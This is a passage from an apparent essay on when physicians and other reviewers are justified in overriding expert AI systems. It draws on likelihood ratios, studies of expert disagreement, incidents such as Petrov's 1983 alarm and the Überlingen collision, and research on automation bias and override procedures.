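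Reviewers may use a second AI as the independent method, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems are each right in 95% of cases with two possible answers. If they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes, so reviewers have a good reason to pause. If they agree and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only about 0.3% of those cases. If half of each system's errors are also errors of the other, both are wrong in about 2.6% of the cases on which they agree.

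Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

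Liu describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked over 12 rounds without finding an error. A tool called OSVerify then found one, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify uses one AI agent to propose errors and another to test whether each is real. This is a single case from someone who helped build the tool, so it is weak evidence that OSVerify is generally better. But once someone has confirmed the error, the 12 clean rounds can't outweigh it.

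### When there is only a feeling

A reviewer who feels that something is off has reason to look again, and she can test the feeling by searching for a specific problem that the other checks cover. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient looks too ill for the AI's diagnosis might find a low blood pressure reading that nobody entered. If she finds nothing, she can still record the feeling, so that she and the hospital can later see how often such feelings were right.

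The feeling that an expert AI is wrong can mislead, because a correct answer can feel wrong too. If the AI detects tumours that physicians overlook, its best findings will often look like mistakes to a physician. A colleague who looks at the same scan and shares her feeling may have been misled in the same way.

### Error or a difference in values

The checks apply to claims that the AI is wrong, but some disagreements involve no such claim. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath and with mild chest pain. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a lung artery. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. An AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in use for more than five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The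 physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, and the patient is afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with such drugs.

PE-TER's recommendation reduces the danger from the clot and Dr Parker's reduces the danger from bleeding, so the principle of erring on the side of safety doesn't determine which to follow. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the research on small clots is mixed and that guidelines allow discretion.

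Dr Parker can separate facts from values by asking what PE-TER predicts under each option and whether she accepts those predictions. Suppose the full dose would prevent a dangerous clot in 3 of 100 similar patients and cause a serious bleed in 2. A patient who considers the two equally bad should take it, but one who considers a bleed twice as bad should decline. Dr Parker can accept both figures and still recommend monitoring for the second patient. She doesn't need evidence against PE-TER's track record to do this, because she isn't disputing its predictions.

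If she thinks the drug would cause a bleed in 6 of 100 such patients, she is making a factual claim and should have to support it. She may be able to, because Pozzi and colleagues imagine PE-TER comparing the patient with others who are stable and "overall healthy", which is a poor comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. That would be a specific error even if the patient had no fear of bleeding.

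The patient's fear can be evidence as well as a preference. If it comes from a serious bleed while taking the same drug, that episode may raise the risk of another, and PE-TER may not have been given that information. If it was, Dr Parker shouldn't count the episode twice when estimating the risk. The patient may also be overestimating the danger, so Dr Parker should explain the actual risk before treating the fear as the patient's settled view, and she should weigh the patient's preference rather than her own.

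### Three incidents

In three well-known incidents, people had to decide whether to trust an automatic system: a missile warning system, a collision alarm and a safety interlock. None of these was an expert AI, but the same checks apply to the people's reasons for doubting them.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported an American missile, then four more. According to a blog post by the medical information company EBSCO, the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and Petrov had only minutes to respond. He reported a false alarm. No official inquiry has been published, so the account depends heavily on his own interviews.

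Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons. He thought a country starting a nuclear war would send more than five missiles. The small number was contrary evidence, because it fitted a false alarm much better than a full attack. He also knew that the system was new, so its reliability rating had no long track record behind it. Ground radar had not confirmed the missiles either, but in the first minutes this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because radar can't detect a missile that is still below the horizon.

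Petrov did not know that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm, so this can't be part of his justification. His grounds for doubt were good but far from conclusive. Passing on a false alarm could have started a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have left his country less time to respond. EBSCO emphasises that he was the only member of his team with civilian training. That may explain why he questioned the computer, but it doesn't strengthen his reasons for doing so.

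On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany, less than a minute from colliding. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates its instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, they received a TCAS instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew were also descending, following their own TCAS instruction, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

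The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation published its report in 2004. The Tupolev crew had no sign that their TCAS had malfunctioned or received false data. They might reasonably have thought that the controller knew about traffic that TCAS had missed, especially since he described an aircraft on their right when the Boeing was on their left. But he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew, so when he repeated his instruction, he was restating his judgment without taking the TCAS warning into account.

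The crew's contrary evidence was therefore weak, and would have been even if the aircraft had missed each other. The investigators found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

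On 2 June 2015, an empty test train stalled on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers. The control system detected that the track ahead was occupied and stopped a train carrying 16 people. Engineers who had not seen the stalled train thought the stop was a mistake and overrode it, and the trains collided. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated the crash and prosecuted the park's operator, found no fault in the track, the trains or the control system. It blamed the operator for lacking a robust procedure for deciding whether to override a stop.

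The ride's earlier technical trouble that day gave the engineers some reason to suspect a false stop, but they had not shown that the system's input was wrong. Not seeing a train is good evidence that the track is clear only if they would have seen a train that was there. Staff had also added a train that day, and there was confusion about how many were running. The engineers could have checked by finding every train and comparing the total with the number in service. The passengers would have had to wait, but a mistaken restart could kill them. Restarting the ride without that count would have been a bad decision even if the track had been clear.

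## When human experts disagree with each other

A physician who thinks an AI has misread a scan can show the scan to her colleagues, but they may disagree with each other. How much she can infer about the AI from their disagreement depends partly on how often experts disagree when no AI is involved.

### How often experts disagree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. Three internationally recognised specialists had already agreed on a diagnosis for every biopsy. The pathologists matched these diagnoses in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. Agreement is probably higher in everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately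 included many biopsies from the harder categories and supplied only one slide per biopsy. But before discussing the cases, the three specialists had themselves all given the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240.

Pathologists disagree in a similar way about skin cancer. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience to diagnose 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Larger panels are less likely to be unanimous, so the 53.5% isn't directly comparable with the breast specialists' 75%. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper skin.

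Physicians also disagree when they grade an AI's work. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two per case, had judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In a subset with more detailed labels, they disagreed in 13.2% of cases if the question involved no uncertainty, 13.4% if the only uncertainty was that medicine had no settled answer, and 28.0% if the question was ambiguous or left out relevant context.

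Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree on a case, leaving most of it unexplained. Even so, when two physicians disagree about an AI's answer, they should check whether either lacks a fact before anyone counts votes.

Studies outside medicine often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, reports a kappa of 0.589 between two experts who graded AI answers to 101 tasks. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management reached 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice at rating consistently. Most of the AI graders in these two studies agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with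 each other, but this doesn't show who was right when the AI graders and experts disagreed.

### Contested reference answers

An AI's track record often comes from comparing its output with reference answers from experts. If the experts disagreed about those answers, the track record is uncertain too.

For 72 of the 792 skin lesions, fewer than five of the eight pathologists agreed on any diagnosis, so Haggenmüller and colleagues let the most experienced one decide. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and gave that label to 37 of the 72 lesions. Those 37 make up nearly a fifth of the invasive melanomas in the dataset. An AI that called one of them non-invasive would be marked wrong, although at least four of the eight pathologists hadn't called it invasive either.

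Errors in the reference answers can make an AI look worse than it is. Suppose each question has two possible answers, an AI is right 95% of the time, the reference answers are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI will match the reference answers only 86% of the time. A reviewer who took 86% as its accuracy would require a likelihood ratio of about 6 to override it, when she should require 19. An AI can also look better than it is if it learns the experts' mistakes. If it reproduced every reference answer, it would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that if experts would reproduce only 70% of the reference answers, an AI's measured agreement with them could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

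*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, describes how managers at a major American hospital evaluated five AI tools that had all scored well against answers from qualified experts. When the managers tried the tools, none met their expectations. The reference answers recorded the experts' conclusions, but not the methods experts use to deal with uncertain cases.

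A hospital should therefore ask who supplied the answers used to score the AI and how often they agreed. Where possible, it should score the AI against later facts instead, such as whether a tumour grew. Otherwise, it should ask for the AI's accuracy on unanimous and split cases separately. If experts split five to three and the AI is marked wrong for giving the same answer as the three, that is weak evidence against it.

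### What one dissenter proves

Suppose that ten experts independently review a correct AI output, and that each of them wrongly rejects correct outputs 20% of the time. The chance that at least one will object is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

If the output were wrong, at least one of the ten experts would almost certainly object, but at least one would very likely object even if it were right. An objection from somebody on the panel therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If one expert objects and the other nine accept the output, the panel's combined judgments are strong evidence that the AI is right.

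When a lawyer calls an expert who rejects an AI's finding, the court should ask how many other experts the lawyer consulted and what they said. If the lawyer asked ten experts and called only the one who disagreed, that expert's objection is weak evidence against the finding. But if the expert points to a specific error that others can confirm, the error still counts, however many experts missed it.

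An expert may also disagree with herself. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pathologist who rejects an AI's diagnosis of atypia might well accept it if she looked at the same biopsy again later.

### Counting the votes

Suppose again that there are two possible answers and that experts err independently of each other and of the AI. If each expert is right 80% of the time, she rejects 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones. Each dissent then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and each vote for the AI has a ratio of 1/4, which cancels one dissent. If $d$ experts dissent and $s$ support the AI, the combined ratio is

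$$4^{\,d-s}.$$

The experts' combined likelihood ratio against the AI must exceed $a/(1-a)$ to justify an override when both kinds of mistake do equal harm, by the odds rule derived earlier, where $a$ is the probability that the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 9. Two dissenters with no supporters are enough, because their combined ratio is 16. A 2–1 split against the AI has a ratio of only 4, so the AI's answer should stand even though most of the experts reject it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 99, and dissenters must outnumber supporters by at least four.

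The table shows how many more dissenters than supporters are needed at other levels of accuracy.

| Each expert is right | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% of the time | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% of the time | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are too low if experts tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if they had the same training and are looking at the same slide. Suppose that shared training leads everyone on the panel to the same answer in half the cases, and they judge independently in the other half. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time would then both reject a wrong AI answer 72% of the time and a correct one 12% of the time. The ratio between these rates is 6, instead of 16 for fully independent experts, which is too low to override the AI that is right 90% of the time.

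More experts of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, the ratio is about 6.3 for three unanimous dissenters and about 4.5 for ten. It falls because unanimity among ten people makes it more likely that shared training produced their answer. A hospital would learn more from someone with different training or from a different test.

Agreement between AI models can reflect shared preferences as well as shared errors. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared how experts and AI models judged literature reviews written by AI. Qwen and DeepSeek models, which come from different companies, agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality measured, including those on which they often disagreed with the experts. The paper suggests that both models gave too much weight to polished writing.

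### Calling in a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) set out the second-opinion approach as a "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion only when the AI contradicts the first physician. They argue that a physician can't settle a disagreement with an AI by exchanging reasons, as she could with a colleague. She would have to either adopt a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject one she can't fault.

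Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with a record of precision who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the physician in charge may not just adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But she could adopt it as her own and take responsibility herself. Losing the chance to question the colleague is a real loss, but the diagnosis is still equally good evidence. They also say that a track record is a general argument that doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. This is a mistake, because the track record sets the starting odds in every case, including that one.

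Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a closely related procedure. A human and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. If each human is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and all of them err independently, the final answer is right with probability

$$ha+h(1-a)h+(1-h)ah.$$

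The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second human sides with that one.

If the humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. If the humans are right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, the procedure is right 88.9% of the time. In that second case, a hospital that always followed the AI would make about six fewer mistakes per 100 patients than one that used the procedure.

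The procedure overrules the AI only when both humans reject its answer. It therefore beats the AI alone exactly when two dissents are enough to outweigh the AI's track record:

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With 80% physicians, this holds until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94%. A rule that helps patients now could harm them after an upgrade.

The rule can still work if the second physician is better than the first. If the first is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, a tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time raises overall accuracy to 95.3%. Berger and colleagues recommend using senior experts as tie-breakers, since most cases never reach them.

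They also tested the procedure on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. People who saw the AI's advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. The procedure requires extra staff, because a second person must decide whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

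A method that does better than one person with advice doesn't necessarily do better than the AI alone. Across the datasets, the AI contradicted the first human with a right answer in about 21% of all cases and with a wrong answer in about 13%. The tie-breaker also rejected 29% of those right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, each about 6% of all cases. So when two people rejected the AI's answer, it was still right about half the time, and overruling it made little difference on average.

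On these figures, the second dissent had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, far below the 4 in the simple calculation. One reason is that people often failed on the same cases as the AI. Many of the participants were laypeople, so specialists might do better, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its physicians' errors are independent of the AI's.

The formula also counts only the second physician's vote, whereas Kempt and Nagel want her to discuss the case. She might examine the patient and find a decisive fact that neither the AI nor her colleague had, so the rule is a good reason to pause and look for one. If she finds nothing new and merely agrees with her colleague, a sufficiently accurate AI should still prevail.

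Kempt and Nagel could reply that they care about responsibility as well as accuracy. But they accept that where no doctor is available, the need for medical care outweighs their concerns about AI diagnosis. Six extra mistakes per 100 patients should also weigh against those concerns, especially since a physician can take responsibility for following the AI.

The rule also leaves agreement unchecked. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so physicians should have to justify agreeing with the AI as well as disagreeing. In the example with 80% physicians and a 90% AI, the procedure makes 7.2 mistakes per 100 cases. In 2 of those, the first physician and the AI agree on the wrong answer, so a second physician never sees the case. Spot checks could catch some of these mistakes, but checking every agreement would use up the time the rule is meant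 to save.

The rule works only if the first physician reaches her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in a blog post about the rule that a physician could work backwards from the AI's diagnosis, and suggest that software that only reacts to her diagnosis could prevent this. The second physician should also record an opinion before she learns what the other two concluded, since the tie-breakers in the tests made their judgments without seeing the AI's.

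### Majorities, supermajorities and discussion

A simple majority vote ignores the AI's track record, but the AI's vote can be weighted to reflect it. If the human experts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, an equally accurate AI should get one vote, an AI that is right 90% of the time should get about one and a half, and an AI that is right 99% of the time should get slightly more than three.

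A supermajority rule makes overrides harder, but a fixed fraction is a poor measure of the evidence. Under a two-thirds rule, panels that split 2–1 and 8–4 against the AI would both override it. If the experts are independent and right 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4 for the first split and 256 for the second. A rule that requires a minimum margin of dissenters over supporters avoids this problem. On a panel of seven, a 5–2 vote has a ratio of 64, which is enough to override an AI that is right 95% of the time but not one that is right 99% of the time. The required margin should also depend on whether a wrong override or a wrong deferral would do more harm.

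Discussion, unlike voting, can change the evidence that experts consider. One expert may point out a detail that the others overlooked, or explain why an apparent abnormality is harmless. But a confident senior colleague can also talk everyone else into a mistake, and five people who agree after hearing the same argument no longer provide five independent opinions. Experts should therefore record their opinions before discussing the case. The specialists in the breast-biopsy study did this, then held meetings to settle the 60 cases on which they had differed. Even then, their agreed diagnosis differed from the other pathologists' most common diagnosis in 17 of the 240 cases.

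Experts may also still disagree after discussion. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten difficult breast biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had not reached a consensus. Thirteen members of a national committee then reviewed the slides and held two more meetings about them.

Better evidence may help more than a better voting rule. At one hospital in the skin-cancer study, the local diagnosis differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases, against 17% to 19% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. Haggenmüller and colleagues report that this hospital often examined ambiguous lesions with a special microscope before surgery, routinely used additional stains on suspicious ones, and required a second person to check every melanoma diagnosis. It's unclear from the study which of these practices explain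 the lower rate, but the first two gave the pathologists more evidence.

### More than one defensible opinion

English negligence law often doesn't require a court to decide which group of experts is right. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had given him no muscle relaxant, and medical opinion was divided on whether they should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

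The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had attended would have put a tube in his airway. The Lords held that expert opinion must have a logical basis, and that a court may reject it if the experts haven't weighed the risks and benefits in a defensible way. They expected courts to do this rarely, and the boy's family lost the case.

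The *Bolam* test is useful for treatment decisions. If an AI recommends a treatment that a responsible group of cardiologists would also choose, other cardiologists' disagreement doesn't show that the AI made a mistake. The test is much less helpful for diagnosis. If one pathologist reports that a biopsy shows cancer and another reports that it doesn't, one of them is wrong, even though both opinions may be reasonable.

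The test also decides only whether a doctor was negligent. A physician who overrides an accurate AI may have the support of respectable colleagues and still make her patients worse off. Courts might eventually use *Bolitho* to narrow this protection by asking whether a body of opinion is logical if it ignores an AI's superior track record. This argument would be strongest if the record came from similar patients and the physicians had no facts that the AI lacked.

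### Choosing between experts as a layperson

Patients, judges and hospital managers often have to decide which expert to believe without being able to assess the medical arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson can look at five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each side, what independent authorities think of the experts, whether the experts have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

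A layperson who doesn't understand an expert's argument can still notice whether the expert answers objections to it. This is useful but risky, since a fluent speaker can be wrong. Qualifications show that someone is an expert, but they rarely settle a dispute between two experts. A financial interest can count against an expert on either side, such as a radiologist who works for the AI's developer or one who fears the AI will replace her.

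Goldman warns against judging a dispute by the number of experts on each side. If a guru's followers accept everything the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. This is an extreme form of the shared-training problem. A manager who hears that six radiologists reject an AI's finding should ask whether each of them read the scan or just accepted the head of department's opinion.

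Past accuracy is the most promising evidence, because a layperson can sometimes check it without understanding how the expert reached a conclusion. In Goldman's example, someone who couldn't have predicted an eclipse can still look up at the right time and see whether the astronomer was right. Few physicians can offer a comparable record of their diagnoses, whereas an expert AI has one by definition. So when physicians with similar credentials disagree about an AI's diagnosis and neither side can name an error, a layperson usually has good reason to follow the AI.

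However, if the reference answers came from experts' opinions, the layperson is still relying on experts, possibly the same ones who now disagree. A record based on later outcomes doesn't have this problem.

### When the split is over values

Experts can also disagree because they want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They practised together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scales. Even so, the reliability of their ratings on the eight qualities was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They differed more over replies about suicide and self-harm than over those about attention deficit disorder.

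The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply was clear about the AI's limitations. One gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, so 92% of the replies got a 2 out of 5 from this psychiatrist. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the more lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither standard. A larger panel would show how many psychiatrists hold each standard, but not which one the AI ought to meet.

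Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches. The study had only three participants, so it can't show how common such conflicts are. Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. The third psychiatrist worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test that by giving people different replies and counting how many continue. If cold replies don't drive people away, the psychiatrist might change the rating without changing any values.

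If people accept the same facts but still disagree about values, neither a vote of experts nor the AI's track record can resolve the disagreement. A choice about a patient's own treatment belongs to the patient. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court moved English and Scottish law in this direction by holding that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Showing that other doctors would also have withheld this information is no longer a sufficient defence.

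A chatbot's standard reply affects many people at once, so the organisation that runs it has to choose a policy, preferably in public and after hearing from users. The organisation could, for example, require every reply about self-harm to remind the user that they are talking to an AI. Reviewers who dislike the policy can argue for changing it, but when they review a particular reply, they only have to check whether it includes the reminder.

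## Running and auditing an override procedure

A hospital that has chosen a standard for overrides still needs a routine its physicians can follow on a busy day, and a way to find out whether their overrides help patients. For an expert AI that reads scans, the routine could be:

1. The physician records her own reading before she sees the AI's.
2. If the two differ, she writes down the contrary evidence.
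3. If that evidence isn't decisive and there is time, a colleague checks it.
4. She lets the AI's finding stand, pauses it or overrides it.
5. She logs the decision and her reasons.
6. The hospital follows up the patient to learn who was right.

### Reasons, costs and evidence for each step

If a physician reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't influence her reading. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The EDPS thinks withholding the AI's output until the reviewer has decided can reduce this effect, but it wants auditors to check whether it does.

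Recording a physician's judgment before and after seeing the AI's prediction also shows how far the AI changed the physician's mind. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this design with 372 Danish primary care physicians to compare how much weight they gave an AI prediction and an equally accurate dipstick test.

The main drawback of a first reading is the time it takes the physician to read every scan in full. She may also become attached to her answer, as clinicians did in several of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A hospital that can't do first readings for every scan could require them for a random sample, which would still be useful for an audit.

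Writing down the contrary evidence takes a minute or two and makes the physician separate facts from her interpretation of the scan. A colleague can check a statement like "a scan from 2016 shows the same shadow", but "I see no tumour" only repeats the disagreement. The evidence that this step helps is indirect. Retail buyers and the better bail judges seem to have gained from information that the system lacked, but the studies of these two groups didn't test whether writing such information down improves decisions.

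For the second check, the EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews an important decision. This colleague can either review the first physician's decision or judge the case without knowing it, which keeps the two opinions more independent. This step takes the most resources, and the tests by Berger and colleagues suggest that a second opinion alone may add little. The colleague's time is probably better spent checking the stated fact, for example by confirming that the old scan belongs to the same patient.

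The physician then compares the evidence with the hospital's threshold. A pause needs a deadline and a default decision, because otherwise the delay itself may determine the outcome. She also needs to be free to decide in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could change its classifications, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

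The log should contain the AI's answer, the version of the system, the physician's first reading, the contrary evidence and the final decision. Keeping the log takes time, and physicians may worry that a patient's lawyer will use it against them. But without it, the hospital can't tell which kinds of reasons lead to good overrides.

Follow-up is slow, and some outcomes never become known, such as what detained defendants would have done if bail judges had released them. The hospital should follow up cases in which the physician accepted the AI's finding as well as those in which she overrode it, or it won't learn which mistakes she let through. Someone else should count the results, because she may misread them even when she sees them. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports an experiment in which doctors relied on an AI's wrong classifications of patients and failed to notice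 that a treatment was useless, even though patients healed at the same rate without it.

### Trusting too much and too little

A reviewer may leave even an obvious mistake in place because an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. In one version the 5 was too harsh, since four answers were correct and the student deserved an 8, and in the other it was too lenient, since only one was correct and the student deserved a 2.

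In the harsh version, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference. That estimate was much less precise, but in a combined analysis the label's effect differed between the two versions.

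Teachers were 1.4 points off even when they thought a colleague had given the grade, so most of the error had nothing to do with AI. A hospital that worries about physicians copying an AI should also worry about them copying each other. The experiment included only wrong grades, so it can't show whether deferring to the AI would have made grading worse overall.

It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent, but also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. But the differences between groups are uncertain, so they are a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

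People may also pay less attention when an AI is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standardised test had measured. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was.

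Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85%-accurate AI spent no longer, while those with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 10 seconds more. The weaker AI therefore seems to have kept people more attentive, but its effect on their decisions is less certain. Recruiters were right about 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a gap that could easily be chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a second measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence.

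Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results by giving its staff a worse AI. This is bad advice if the company could simply follow the better AI, which would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters overrode it in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%. Even recruiters with a nearly perfect AI were right only about 85% of the time, because they kept overriding it. Unnecessary overrides were a problem, and inattention may have been one too.

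One visible mistake can also make people trust an AI too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Many avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. Suppose a hospital's AI has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and then makes one more mistake. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%, which is no reason to change how often anyone overrides it. But if the mistake reveals a fault that affects other cases, such as mixed-up patient files, the hospital should look for those cases.

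*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. The first error leads to too many overrides, and the second makes radiologists too confident when they and the AI agree. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not correct both errors.

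### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

A physician who weighs the evidence perfectly may still defer too often if she expects more blame for a mistake made against the AI's advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of this among bail judges in Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges could learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law that month added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

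Judges then released more of these defendants without money bail. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised such releases by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions also changed for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new from their risk level.

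Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the state had recommended release. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. For example, some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, because it came from the legislature.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the same incentive. Suppose that an AI recommends a biopsy and the physician is considering sending the patient home. Let $c_1$ be the harm of an unnecessary biopsy and $c_2$ the harm of a missed cancer. She should send the patient home if the probability of cancer is no higher than

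$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}.$$

Now suppose that missing a cancer the AI had flagged would cost her an extra $\Delta$, in blame or a lawsuit. She will send the patient home only if the probability is no higher than

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2+\Delta}.$$

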